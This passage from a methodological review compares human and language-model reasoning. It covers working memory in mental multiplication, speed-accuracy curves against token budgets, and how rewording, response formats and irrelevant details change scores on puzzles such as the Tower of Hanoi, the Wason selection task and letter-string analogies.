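Another prompt told the models to keep a fixed key in mind while they traced the code, and this hardly changed their scores. The researchers infer that limited working memory doesn't cause models' errors as it does people's. The test is too weak to show this, because the key stays in the context window and the model doesn't have to remember it, whereas the students in De Neys's experiment had to remember a dot pattern while they reasoned.

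### Multiplying without paper

Multiplication is a good example because people agree on the method and the memory load is easy to count. To work out 62 × 79 mentally by the school method, a person calculates 9 × 62 = 558, remembers it while calculating 70 × 62 = 4,340, and adds the two to get 4,898. If the problem is on a screen, they hold at most three digits plus whatever they are calculating. If they have only heard it, they must also remember the problem's four digits, which brings the total to seven. It is much easier to calculate 62 × 80 = 4,960 and subtract 62.

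To multiply 347 × 682 in their head, a person first adds the partial products 694 and 27,760 to get 28,454. They must remember that sum while calculating 600 × 347 = 208,200, then add the two. This means holding five digits in memory if the problem stays in view, and eleven if it doesn't. An ordinary person can repeat about seven digits when doing nothing else. So a patient adult could probably do many two-digit problems with the numbers in view, and most adults would fail most three-digit ones. These are predictions based on memory load, and practice would change them a great deal, as it does for mental calculators.

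A model that writes its answer straight away faces a different difficulty, which *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) sets out column by column. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, so that 62 has a_0 = 2 and a_1 = 6, and 79 has b_0 = 9 and b_1 = 7. For column k, let s_k be the sum of all products a_i × b_j with i + j = k, and let r_k be the carry out of that column, with nothing carried into column 0. Then:

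digit in column k = last digit of (s_k + r_(k−1))

r_k = (s_k + r_(k−1)) ÷ 10, rounded down

| Column | Products | With the carry | Digit | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 9 = 18 | 18 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 × 7 + 6 × 9 = 68 | 69 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 × 7 = 42 | 48 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | none | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A schoolchild starts with the 8 on the right and carries leftward. A model normally writes the answer from the left, so it has to do nearly all the work before it writes the first digit, 4, which depends on the carries from every other column. The number of one-digit products also grows with the square of the length, from 4 for a pair of two-digit numbers to 25 for a pair of five-digit numbers.

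Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small models 16,991 multiplications without letting them write out steps. Overall accuracy ranged from 25.0% to 60.8%. Gemma 4 E2B got 40% of the two-digit problems right but only 2.6% of the three-digit ones. Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% of the three-digit problems right.

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) made models answer at once. After seeing ten solved examples, Qwen3.5-397B was right 90.6% of the time when multiplying four-digit numbers, which is probably well ahead of an ordinary person without paper. But it got almost nothing right on problems that nest five to seven arithmetic operations, which a person without paper could at least work through one operation at a time.

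The models' errors are only partly like people's. In Bolton's study, problems with more carries were harder, and carries are also what a person has to remember. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, so the model had the rough size right. But when it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. A person who forgets to carry a one would be off by one, which turns an odd digit even or an even digit odd. This odd-even pattern was weaker in the other two Qwen models and absent from Llama and Gemma.

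### Multiplying with written steps

On paper, a person multiplying two numbers needs only the times tables and a small carry at each step. They don't have to remember a number like 28,454, and the length of the numbers matters little, except that longer ones take more patience and make a slip more likely.

Models that write out their steps also make mistakes. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B works out 62 × 79 by long multiplication. It gets both partial products right but adds them incorrectly, getting 4,858 instead of 4,898. After further training, it gets the sum right.

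Written steps also have to break up the hard part of a problem. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a six-layer model learned to write out partial products such as 900 × 40 = 36,000 correctly. The format then required it to sum as many as nine numbers in one step. It wrote 43,992 for 983 × 43 instead of 42,269, and it scored zero on multi-digit multiplication overall. The same model could add two numbers almost perfectly, so writing a running total after each addition would probably have helped. A person who wrote down six partial products and then had to add them in their head would have similar difficulty.

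Whether a model writes out its steps can depend on its training. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes models trained on multiplication examples, only 10% or 25% of which included the working. The models' most likely answers stayed close to 0% correct. But when the software picked tokens at random according to the models' probabilities, accuracy in some runs rose to roughly the share of examples with working, as if the models were right whenever they wrote out the steps. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, then raised accuracy from about 0% to 100%. Before reinforcement learning, a test of only the models' most likely answers would have found no ability to multiply.

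## Time limits and thinking budgets

Scratch paper only helps people who have time to use it. The students who traced scrambled code had 75 minutes for 12 functions, so a student who wrote out twelve additions for one function had less time for the others. Removing the time limit doesn't solve this, because each person still decides when to stop thinking and answer. A reasoning model's score depends on its thinking budget in much the same way.

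### Speed against accuracy

People who hurry make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces the first evidence of this in decision tasks to 1911, when the psychologist Henmon asked people which of two nearly equal lines was longer. Their accuracy varied systematically with the time they took.

In the standard explanation, people collect evidence bit by bit and answer when it passes a threshold. If the threshold is low, they answer quickly, but a few misleading bits can push them to the wrong answer. If it is high, they take longer and the misleading bits average out. Experimenters can't see where someone has set the threshold, and most of them tell people to be both fast and accurate, which leaves each person to choose a compromise.

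An experimenter can trace the trade-off by giving people the same task under several deadlines. Accuracy usually starts at the level of guessing, climbs quickly and then levels off. A common formula for the curve is:

accuracy at time t = g + (m − g) × (1 − e^(−r(t − s)))

Here g is the score from guessing, m is the ceiling, r is the rate at which accuracy climbs, and s is the time people need before they can do better than guessing. The table below uses invented numbers for two people answering yes-or-no questions. Both start doing better than guessing after two seconds. Ann has a rate of 0.2 per second and a ceiling of 80%, and Boris has a rate of 0.05 per second and a ceiling of 95%.

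| Time allowed | Ann | Boris |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 64% | 56% |
| 10 seconds | 74% | 65% |
| 30 seconds | 80% | 84% |
| 60 seconds | 80% | 93% |

Ann looks like the better reasoner when given ten seconds, but Boris does when given a minute. An accuracy figure reported without a time is one point on a curve of accuracy against time, and the reader can't tell which. For this reason, *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* warns against using speed or accuracy alone to measure ability.

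Heitz and Randall Engle asked people to name the middle letter in strings such as HHSHH, with deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. People with high and low working memory scores both started at chance and ended at about the same accuracy, but the low scorers needed more time to reach it. Testing only at a middling deadline would have suggested that the low scorers were worse at the task, while testing only at a long one would have shown no difference.

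### Reasoning against the clock

Deadlines also affect logical reasoning. In 2005 the psychologists Evans and Curtis-Holmes gave people arguments, some of which were valid but had unbelievable conclusions, such as that whales can walk. People who had to answer within 10 seconds were much more likely than people without a limit to go by whether the conclusion was believable, a tendency known as belief bias, and they gave far fewer logically correct answers.

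One explanation is that people have a quick way of thinking that relies on belief and a slow one that uses logic, and that the deadline cuts off the slow one. Thompson et al. (2018) challenge this division because people can also reach logical answers quickly. A deadline may instead make all reasoning sloppier, which shows up as belief bias when a believable wrong answer is available.

Prystawski and Goodman (2025), in *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, tested people on a task with no tempting wrong answer. People learned how five lights on a machine were connected in a chain, where each neighbouring pair was either always in the same state or always in opposite states. They practised on neighbouring pairs until they got at least 15 out of 16 right twice in a row. Then they saw the state of one light and had to predict the state of another, up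 to four steps away. Half of the 162 people had 5 seconds per question and half had no limit.

Prystawski and Goodman found that the deadline hurt accuracy even on one-step questions, which people had just practised. They had expected it to hurt mainly the questions that needed several steps. Without the limit, the odds of a correct answer were about eight times higher on the one-step questions, enough to raise someone's accuracy from 70% to 95%, and about four times higher on the longer ones.

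The researchers suggest that hurried people still go through the steps but make more errors at each one. Suppose a person gets a step wrong with probability p. Each error flips the answer from on to off or back, so two errors cancel out, and the answer is right whenever the number of errors is even. For n steps this gives:

probability of a correct answer = (1 + (1 − 2p)^n) / 2

| Steps | 10% error per step | 30% error per step |
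|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% |
| 2 | 82% | 58% |
| 3 | 76% | 53% |
| 4 | 70% | 51% |

A person who gets each step wrong 30% of the time has close to chance accuracy after three steps. An evaluator who saw only that result might conclude that the person could not chain inferences at all.

Some of the loss in accuracy in the experiment may come from late answers, which counted as wrong. But people without a limit took a median of 3.5 seconds, so most of their answers would have met the deadline. Human baselines with a "generous" time limit may therefore be lower than baselines without one, even if nearly everyone finishes in time.

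### What counts as time for a model

Prystawski and Goodman also imitated the deadline in small language models. They made each model work out the lights one by one, but took its prediction from an earlier layer, so it did less computation per step. Predictions from the fourth of eight layers resembled those of people with the deadline, and predictions from the sixth resembled those of people without it. *Linking forward-pass dynamics in Transformers and real-time human processing* (2025) also treats the processing inside a model as a possible counterpart of human processing over time. For reasoning models, though, researchers usually look at the length of the chain of thought.

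Elapsed time depends on the chips that run the model and on how many other people are using them, so a team at MIT counted tokens instead, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains. Token counts are useful within one model but poor for comparing models, because developers split text into tokens differently and one token takes more computation in a large model than in a small one. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), GPT-5.2 used an average of 7,611 reasoning tokens per trial at its peak, while Claude Opus 4.6 used 1,076 on the same task. This difference doesn't show that the task was seven times as hard for GPT-5.2.

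People and models can be compared by cost, but prices depend on the market as well as on the work. *Multimodal LLM vs. Human-Measured Features for AI Predictions of Autism* shows how far time, tokens and cost can diverge. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 61 seconds and cost 11.3 cents per home video. Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking took 56 seconds and cost 3.2 cents, although it used the most thinking tokens of any model tested. A person took 5 to 10 minutes to annotate a video and cost $5 to $10, so Pro was 5 to 10 times faster but 44 to 88 times cheaper.

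The gap between elapsed time and total work is even larger when many copies of a model work at once. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents found a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, they worked about 880,000 hours in total. A mathematician who works 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to work that long.

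Both figures are correct, but they suggest very different human baselines. A mathematician with 88 hours would be far too weak a baseline, and no one could work for 440 years. The fairest human counterpart is probably the whole field, whose members have worked on the problem for decades, though nobody knows for how many hours in total. An agent-hour also differs from a person-hour, since an agent may write much faster than a person but spend much of its time repeating other agents' work.

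### Do tokens behave like human time?

If the number of tokens a model uses rises and falls with the time people need, researchers can treat tokens as a rough counterpart to human thinking time, even without a conversion rate. Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT reported this pattern in *PNAS* in November 2025. They compared human response times with the length of DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought on seven kinds of problem, including arithmetic, logic and puzzles with coloured grids. The number of participants ranged from 24 for syllogisms to 310 for problems about relations.

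Within one kind of problem, the correlation between tokens and human time averaged 0.57, so tokens explain roughly a third of the variation in how long people took. Across the seven kinds it was 0.97, but this is less informative because it rests on only seven points, and almost any measure of work would put grid puzzles above simple sums. The correlation within each kind is the better test because it shows whether the model uses more tokens on the particular problems that take people longer.

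In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) repeated the comparison on problems where people choose the better of two explanations for a pair of events. In one problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The two explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone and that Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the phone is the better one. Arthur gave 160 of these problems to 120 people, with about 30 people answering each.

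Longer problems take longer to read, so Arthur removed the effect of length before calculating the correlations, which ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model told to think step by step, had a correlation of 0.20, but its difference from DeepSeek-R1 was not statistically significant. Even the best reasoning model explained only about 35% of the variation in human times that was not noise. Single model runs are noisy too, and averaging 25 runs of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, raised its correlation from 0.41 to 0.55.

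Several researchers objected to the MIT result in *PNAS*. Marin Dujmović argued that two systems can behave alike and work differently, as a bird and a car can. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were not claiming a shared mechanism. That reply is enough for matching budgets, which only requires that human thinking time and the length of the model's reasoning both rise with difficulty. Ivan Vankov and colleagues made the more damaging point that models write long chains of thought even for 2 + 2, perhaps out of habit.

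A small experiment with mazes supports the idea of habit. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a language model from scratch on 500,000 mazes and the steps a standard search program took to solve them. The number of steps gave an exact measure of difficulty. On new mazes of the same type, the model solved 80% and wrote more on the harder ones. On some other types, the length of its working was unrelated to difficulty. On empty grids with no walls, it solved only 5 out of 100 and sometimes wrote until it reached its 32,000-token limit.

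Palod and colleagues conclude that length depends on how familiar a problem is, not on how much computation it needs. But their model learned only by imitating worked solutions, whereas reasoning models like DeepSeek-R1 also learn from rewards for correct answers. This difference seems to matter. Yueqing Hu and colleagues found that models trained to imitate a reasoning model matched human times much less well than the original, with an average correlation of 0.34 versus 0.64. The maze result is therefore a good reason to distrust token counts on unfamiliar problems, but weak evidence that they are meaningless in general.

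### Who keeps trying

Even if models and people agree on which problems are hard, they may react differently to them. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the data behind the MIT study, comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On the grid puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed chains of thought were about 26% longer than their successful ones.

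Some people seem to have given up early. The fastest quarter of failed human attempts had a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. The models' failed attempts contained more words like "wait" and "hmm" than their successful attempts of the same length.

The pattern was similar but weaker on intuitive judgments. It was mixed on a third task, about relations, where successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately. The models made only five to eight errors each on that task, so this result is weak evidence. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so Wang compared different models on the same puzzle, not repeated attempts by one model.

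If the result holds up, an unlimited test biases the comparison between humans and models, because the human score includes people who lost interest. A model's long failures also make its average token count a poor guide to how many tokens it needs to succeed.

### Does the effort setting change anything?

Many reasoning models have a setting for reasoning effort, often low, medium or high, but changing it may barely affect how many tokens a model uses. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested all three settings on two GPT-OSS models and six of the MIT tasks. On arithmetic, the number of tokens hardly changed. The correlation with human times across tasks was 0.89 at every setting.

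Hu and Wang think the setting only caps how much the model may write, while training decides how much it writes on each problem. They take the steady correlation as evidence that the match with human times is robust. But as they note, a steady correlation is uninformative if the setting didn't change the length, and mostly it didn't. Their best evidence against Vankov's idea of habit is that sums with more numbers, more digits or a carry got longer chains of thought than simpler sums in 47 of 48 comparisons.

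The effort setting has a much larger effect in some other models. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* estimates that GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort in one simulated choice task, and over 100 times as much at medium. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained its newer model to respond to effort without any hard cap. Long chains of thought reduced the model's reward, especially when the effort value was low, so it learned to write less at low effort. Whether the effort setting limits token use or only influences it therefore depends on the model, and researchers have to check how many tokens the model actually used.

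More effort doesn't always help. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports diminishing returns as effort rises, and some cases where accuracy falls. Extra tokens were still worthwhile at very high effort on AIME, a mathematics competition, but added little on a test that relies more on recalling facts. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), which covers eight models, higher effort often raised the overall success rate, but models failed some tasks they had solved at lower effort. People can also do worse when they deliberate, for example on some tasks that are easier to do by intuition. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2025) tested models on tasks of this kind, and on one of them OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before answering, scored 36.3 points lower than GPT-4o.

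### Comparing whole curves

A better comparison tests people and models at several budgets and plots accuracy against budget. For people, Heitz's review suggests first testing some without a limit to see how long they take, then choosing deadlines that cover more than that range. Three deadlines are enough to fit a curve, though five to eight are common. Each person should get the deadlines in random order, because otherwise practice would make the later ones look easier.

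For models, Wang proposes assigning token budgets at random, running the same model on the same problem several times at each budget, and making it give an answer when the budget runs out. The quantity to estimate is:

p(correct | do(B = b), model, problem)

P(correct | do(B = b)) is the chance of a correct answer when the researcher sets the budget B to b. The "do" distinguishes a budget set by the researcher from a length the model chooses for itself. Models tend to write longer chains of thought on hard problems and get more of them wrong, so accuracy could fall as the chosen length rises even if extra tokens always helped.

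Researchers should also decide whether to announce the limit. People who know the deadline can plan for it, while people who get a surprise signal must answer with what they have so far. Heitz cites one study that found similar curves from both methods, with slightly lower scores for the surprise signal. A model stopped without warning may lose much more, because its chain of thought may not have reached an answer. The safest choice is to tell both people and models their limit in advance, and to treat late human answers and unfinished model answers the same way.

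The ceilings of the two curves can be compared directly because both are in percent correct. If people level off at 90% and the model at 70%, the model is worse on this test however tokens are converted into minutes. Comparing how quickly the curves climb needs a shared unit, which in practice means seconds or money. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* adds that ranking set-ups by token charges alone can give the wrong order, because users also spend time waiting. So a report should give tokens, elapsed time and price for the model, and minutes and pay for the people. If several copies of the model worked in parallel, it should also give their number.

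If a model's accuracy is still rising at the largest budget, the test hasn't reached its limit, and the same is true of people who are still improving at the longest deadline. If accuracy levels off, that is better evidence of a limit, provided that the model used the extra budget. Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that models wrote less on the hardest puzzles while still well below their output limits, so a plot of accuracy against budget also needs to show the tokens used.

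## Wording, response format and practice

People can fail a puzzle because of how it is described, even with plenty of time and a pencil. Psychologists have known this since the 1970s, when they began testing people on isomorphs, which are puzzles with the same structure but different descriptions. Rewording a problem can lower people's scores, sometimes by a great deal. Yet critics of language models often reword a problem that a model has solved and, if its score drops, conclude that the model was only matching patterns.

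### One puzzle, three stories

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put it on a smaller one. John Hayes and Herbert Simon gave the three-disk puzzle new stories about monsters and globes, each in three sizes. In one story the monsters pass globes to each other, and in another they change the sizes of the globes they hold. The versions match move for move:

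| | Disks and pegs | Monsters pass globes | Monsters resize globes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | A disk goes to another peg | A globe goes to another monster | A globe changes to another size |
| What may move | The smallest disk on a peg | The largest globe a monster holds | Of several globes of one size, the one the largest monster holds |
| Where it may not go | Onto a smaller disk | To a monster with a larger globe | To the size of a larger monster's globe |

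People took about twice as long to solve the resizing version as the passing version. In 1985 Kenneth Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon tried more versions, and the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, the original with disks and pegs.

Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, attribute the difference to working memory. With real disks, a player can see whether a move is legal. In the passing game, the player must compare globes in two different places and remember one of the sizes. In the resizing game, the player must imagine the globe at its new size before comparing anything. The rules take up memory too. Kotovsky and Kushmerick estimate three or four chunks per rule for passing and four or five for resizing, and their computer simulation of the players can hold only about five chunks.

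People who were still learning the rules could not plan even two moves ahead. They moved slowly and ended this phase no nearer the goal than they began. They then moved quickly to the solution in the last minute or so, at much the same speed in every version. An evaluator who had stopped everyone early might have concluded that people can plan with disks but not with globes, when those given globes only needed more time to learn the rules.

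Pencil and paper don't fully make up for being unable to manipulate a puzzle directly. *Thinking With a Mouse* reports that people who could manipulate a resizing puzzle directly solved it in half the time others took with pencil and paper.

### Four cards

Peter Wason's selection task, from the 1960s, is a better-known case. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether a card with a D on one side always has a 3 on the other. Most people choose D, and many add the 3. The right answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 3 could.

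Only 5 of the first 128 students to try the task got it right, according to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*. Students have not done much better since. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the task to recruit for a brain-imaging study, 16% of one sample and 12% of another got it right (*The Brain Structure and Intrinsic Characters of Falsification Thinking*, 2021).

The success rate depends heavily on what the rule is about. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, combined 228 experiments:

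| Kind of rule | Experiments | Chose the right pair |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract, such as letters and numbers | 104 | 19% |
| Everyday, such as destinations and means of transport | 44 | 29% |
| Rules that people must obey, such as a drinking age | 80 | 64% |

These percentages exclude people who made unusual selections, so they somewhat overstate how well people did. In one experiment that Ragni and colleagues describe, 20 of 351 people chose the right pair, which is 6% of everyone but 9% of those who made one of the four standard selections.

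The jump to 64% also overstates the effect of a familiar setting, because the drinking-age version changes the question as well as the content. It asks which people might be breaking a rule, whereas the original asks whether a rule is true. Everyday rules raise scores by only 10 points. Psychologists don't agree on why this happens. Ragni and colleagues counted at least 15 theories, a situation they call "embarrassing for cognitive science".

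Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, wrote new card problems and gave them to people and models. Everyone had to pick exactly two cards, so a random choice would be right one time in six. People did no better than that overall, and a bonus for good performance didn't help. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. The larger models generally outperformed the people, and they too did better on realistic rules.

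Even this comparison was not fully matched. People clicked on cards one at a time and could change their minds before moving on, while the models had to write both choices at once. People also had to choose two cards, so they could not turn over D alone, as 36% did in the abstract experiments that Ragni and colleagues combined. This makes the human scores hard to compare with older ones.

People also scored lower after rewording in these experiments, so a lower score does not prove that a system cannot reason. A drop does show that success depends on the content of the problem, which counts against any claim that the system applies logic regardless of subject. But the new wording may also have added a separate difficulty, as the monster stories did.

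### Letters in the wrong order

The longest-running dispute over rewording concerns letter-string problems, such as working out what i j k l becomes if a b c d becomes a b c e. Most people say i j k m. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave many such problems to GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates, and GPT-3 beat the average student on most types. They concluded that GPT-3 had developed an ability to reason by analogy.

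But GPT-3's training text is full of the ordinary alphabet, so it might have learned these sequences without learning to see analogies. Hodel and West tested this in *Response* (2023) by shuffling the alphabet and stating the new order before the problem. They also widened the step from one letter to two. For example, if a shuffled alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n and x y l becomes x y w, the last letter has moved two places, so b f z should become b f n. GPT-3 did worse on problems like these.

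Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then tested 263 people, who solved 14 problems each, and GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some of their alphabets had 2 to 20 letters out of place, and others used symbols instead of letters. On simple problems, people stayed accurate with the new alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. On harder problems, which might also reverse the second string or double its letters, people and models did poorly even with the ordinary alphabet.

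Lewis and Mitchell's online participants scored higher than Webb's undergraduates had on the simplest problems with the ordinary alphabet, so GPT-3's lead over humans in 2023 may have depended partly on which people it was compared with.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the shuffled problems require counting, which language models do badly. To move two places along an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to know each letter's position. When they let GPT-4 run code to count, it solved the problems with the shuffled alphabet and wider step about as well as people. Without code, it did as badly as the critics had reported. Millière and Rathkopf find the explanation plausible. People also have to keep track of their steps, but they can look back at the printed alphabet as they go.

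Code is a big aid, and the human participants did not have it. But a program that finds a letter's position does not work out what changed in the first string or how to apply that change to the second, so if GPT-4 used code only for counting, it did the analogical part itself.

Counting is a less convincing explanation for Lewis and Mitchell's simplest problems. Many of them only require the next or previous letter, which the models could usually name when asked directly. Counting also can't easily explain the results on another task, filling the gap in a grid of digits. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap from the bottom right corner to a random position, people did as well as before and the models did much worse. When they replaced the digits with symbols, neither group's score changed much. On a third task, matching stories, the order of the answer choices affected the models but not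 the people.

Both sides agree that these three models did badly on shuffled alphabets without help, but they disagree about why. Lewis and Mitchell's results weaken the claim that GPT-3 had a general ability to draw analogies. But Lewis and Mitchell cut off each model's answer at the closing bracket and left chains of thought and reasoning models for later work. The human participants had the alphabet in front of them and 20 to 30 minutes for the whole set. A closer match would let the models write out the steps or make people answer at a glance. The results therefore provide little evidence about reasoning models, which can work through a strange alphabet letter by letter before answering.

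### Asking for a judgement or reading the probabilities

A researcher who wants to know whether a model prefers "every child has studied" to "every child have studied" can number the sentences and ask which is better English. But the researcher can also skip the question and use the probabilities that the model computes for each next word. The probability of a whole sentence is their product:

P(sentence) = P(word 1) × P(word 2, given word 1) × P(word 3, given words 1 and 2) × …

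Both sentences begin with "every child", so only the later words can make their probabilities differ. Suppose the model gives "has" a probability of 0.05 as the next word and "have" a probability of 0.001, and gives "studied" the same probability after either. The correct sentence is then 50 times as likely, so the model passes.

Hu and Frank compared two ways of testing a model's grammar in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024). One compares the probabilities the model assigns to sentences, and the other asks the model which numbered sentence is better English. The probabilities often gave better results. To answer the question, a model has to understand what "better English" means and match each sentence to its number, and a small model may fail at that even if it has learned the grammar.

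Hu and Frank also compared producing an answer with choosing one from a list. Choosing is usually easier for children, who may recognise a right answer that they would not have said. But Hu and Frank cite other research that found models doing better when they produced their own answers, across a range of models and tasks, even though picking from a list demands less precise probabilities. The easier format for people is therefore not always easier for a model. The difficulty of choosing also depends on what else is on the list, as the experiments with picture labels showed.

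Researchers can read a model's probabilities directly but not a person's, so human baselines for grammar usually consist of judgements. Comparing these judgements with a model's probabilities means that the people had to make a judgement and the model did not. That is reasonable for testing whether the model has learned a rule of grammar, but a test of whether it can do what the people did should give both the same prompt.

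Probabilities are harder to interpret in tests of reasoning, because a sentence can be improbable for reasons unrelated to logic. "Whales can walk" is an unlikely sentence even when it follows from the premises. Lampinen and colleagues therefore corrected each answer's probability for how likely that answer was to begin with. The models' mistakes on the card task differed from people's after this correction, but looked more human in some cases without it.

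The problem is worse for base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, argue that a base model's output may not be an attempt to answer at all. A good textbook sometimes prints a wrong answer to explain the mistake, so a wrong answer can be an accurate prediction of what comes next.

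Researchers have found a mechanism in some language models that ignores names that have already appeared twice and outputs the one that is left. Given "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", that mechanism would produce C, which is correct. Given "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", it would also produce C, which is a fallacy. An evaluator might count one success and one failure of reasoning, although the model did the same thing both times. Human participants at least know that they are supposed to answer the question.

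### Everyday scenes

Small changes of wording lead people to make mistakes even when the subject is familiar. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenes with a blank and two possible endings. In one, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets warmer or colder. People and models nearly always got this right. When the soup was on the table instead, both groups tended to say it would still get warmer.

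People averaged 71%, where guessing would give 50%. They were right 92% of the time when an event changed something's state, but 79% when a small rewording meant that nothing should change. They also did better on compass directions when the scene mentioned a distant city than when it mentioned a painting (64% against 58%), although turning around doesn't change whether you are north of either one.

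Changing only the object could matter even more. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people said the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same about stew.

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people, like models, mostly match patterns when they reason about everyday events. They argue that the errors weren't lapses of attention, because a second group of 70 people tended to repeat their mistakes. Getting a question wrong once raised the odds of getting it wrong again by a factor of 3.84, and people also justified their wrong answers.

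Repeated mistakes rule out carelessness, but participants may still have consistently read the question differently from how it was intended. A score below 1% can't come from guessing, so nearly everyone must have had a reason to choose "warmer". People cook stew, and readers usually assume that a writer mentions a stove because it matters to the story, so participants may have supposed that Ali was about to heat the stew. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that the scenes are somewhat ambiguous, which is why they asked only for the more likely ending.

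Without the human scores, the models' results would have looked like a familiar failure. Gemma 4 12B, the open model whose answers followed the human pattern most closely, scored 61%. The larger Gemma 4 31B did about as well as people, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. The two strongest models answered less like people because they avoided mistakes that people made.

Studdiford and Lupyan also identified the attention heads that responded most to the particular objects in a scene, and those that responded most to the relation being tested, such as "north of". Switching off the first set made the models' answers much less like people's, while switching off the second had far less effect. This is good evidence about why the models resemble people, but only indirect evidence about people themselves.

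### Buttons that people could not press

The response format can also prevent people from making mistakes that models can make. In the guessing game from *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others show red half the time. Players try buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then say which one is different. In each round, up to three of the buttons are unavailable.

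People played on a screen that accepted only valid choices. The models typed their choices, so they could waste a round by naming a button that was out of use or replying with something that was not a button.

People found the right button in about 61% of games, roughly level with the best models. Perfect play would succeed in 67.8%, and guessing in 25%. The researchers split the shortfall into points lost by trying the wrong buttons and points lost by drawing the wrong conclusion from the results:

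| | Lost by trying the wrong buttons | Lost by drawing the wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Models with extended reasoning | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

The researchers treat the rate of invalid choices as a measure of how well models follow the rules, not as a difference from people. But a wasted round also leaves a model with less evidence, which would add to its losses in the first column. When the researchers repeated one analysis without the games in which a model had tried an invalid button, extended reasoning still helped models more with conclusions than with choosing buttons. That analysis compared models with each other, so it can't be used to tell how much of the gap between models and people comes from wasted rounds. The researchers could find out by asking a model to choose again after an invalid reply, as the screen in effect did for people.

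### A sentence that does not matter

Another way to change the wording without changing the answer is to add irrelevant information. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Shi and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to each arithmetic word problem. In one problem, Kim grows saplings from a quarter of 80 cherry pits and then sells 6, which leaves 14. Adding that Kim's mother plants 20 potatoes doesn't change the answer.

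Models did much worse when a problem included an extra, irrelevant sentence. *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) confirmed this with Llama 2 70B, which wrote out its reasoning every time. The drop was larger when the sentence was on the same topic as the problem. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant sentences did not consistently help, but having it first extract the relevant parts of the problem raised accuracy by about 10 to 12%.

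There seem to be no published human scores on these problems, though psychologists have studied similar ones. *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math* (2024) cites a 1999 study of how irrelevant information intrudes on the working memory of poor problem solvers, and *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems* (2025) cites a comparison of word problems with and without irrelevant information. But those studies used different problems, so their scores can't serve as a baseline for these.

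The added sentence may affect people too. Those used to school problems may expect every number to have a use, just as readers of the stew scene probably expected the stove to have one. It can also make a problem ambiguous. Once Kim's mother appears, the "she" in "how many cherry saplings does she have left?" could be either woman. Shi and colleagues reworded the question in such cases so that the original answer still held.

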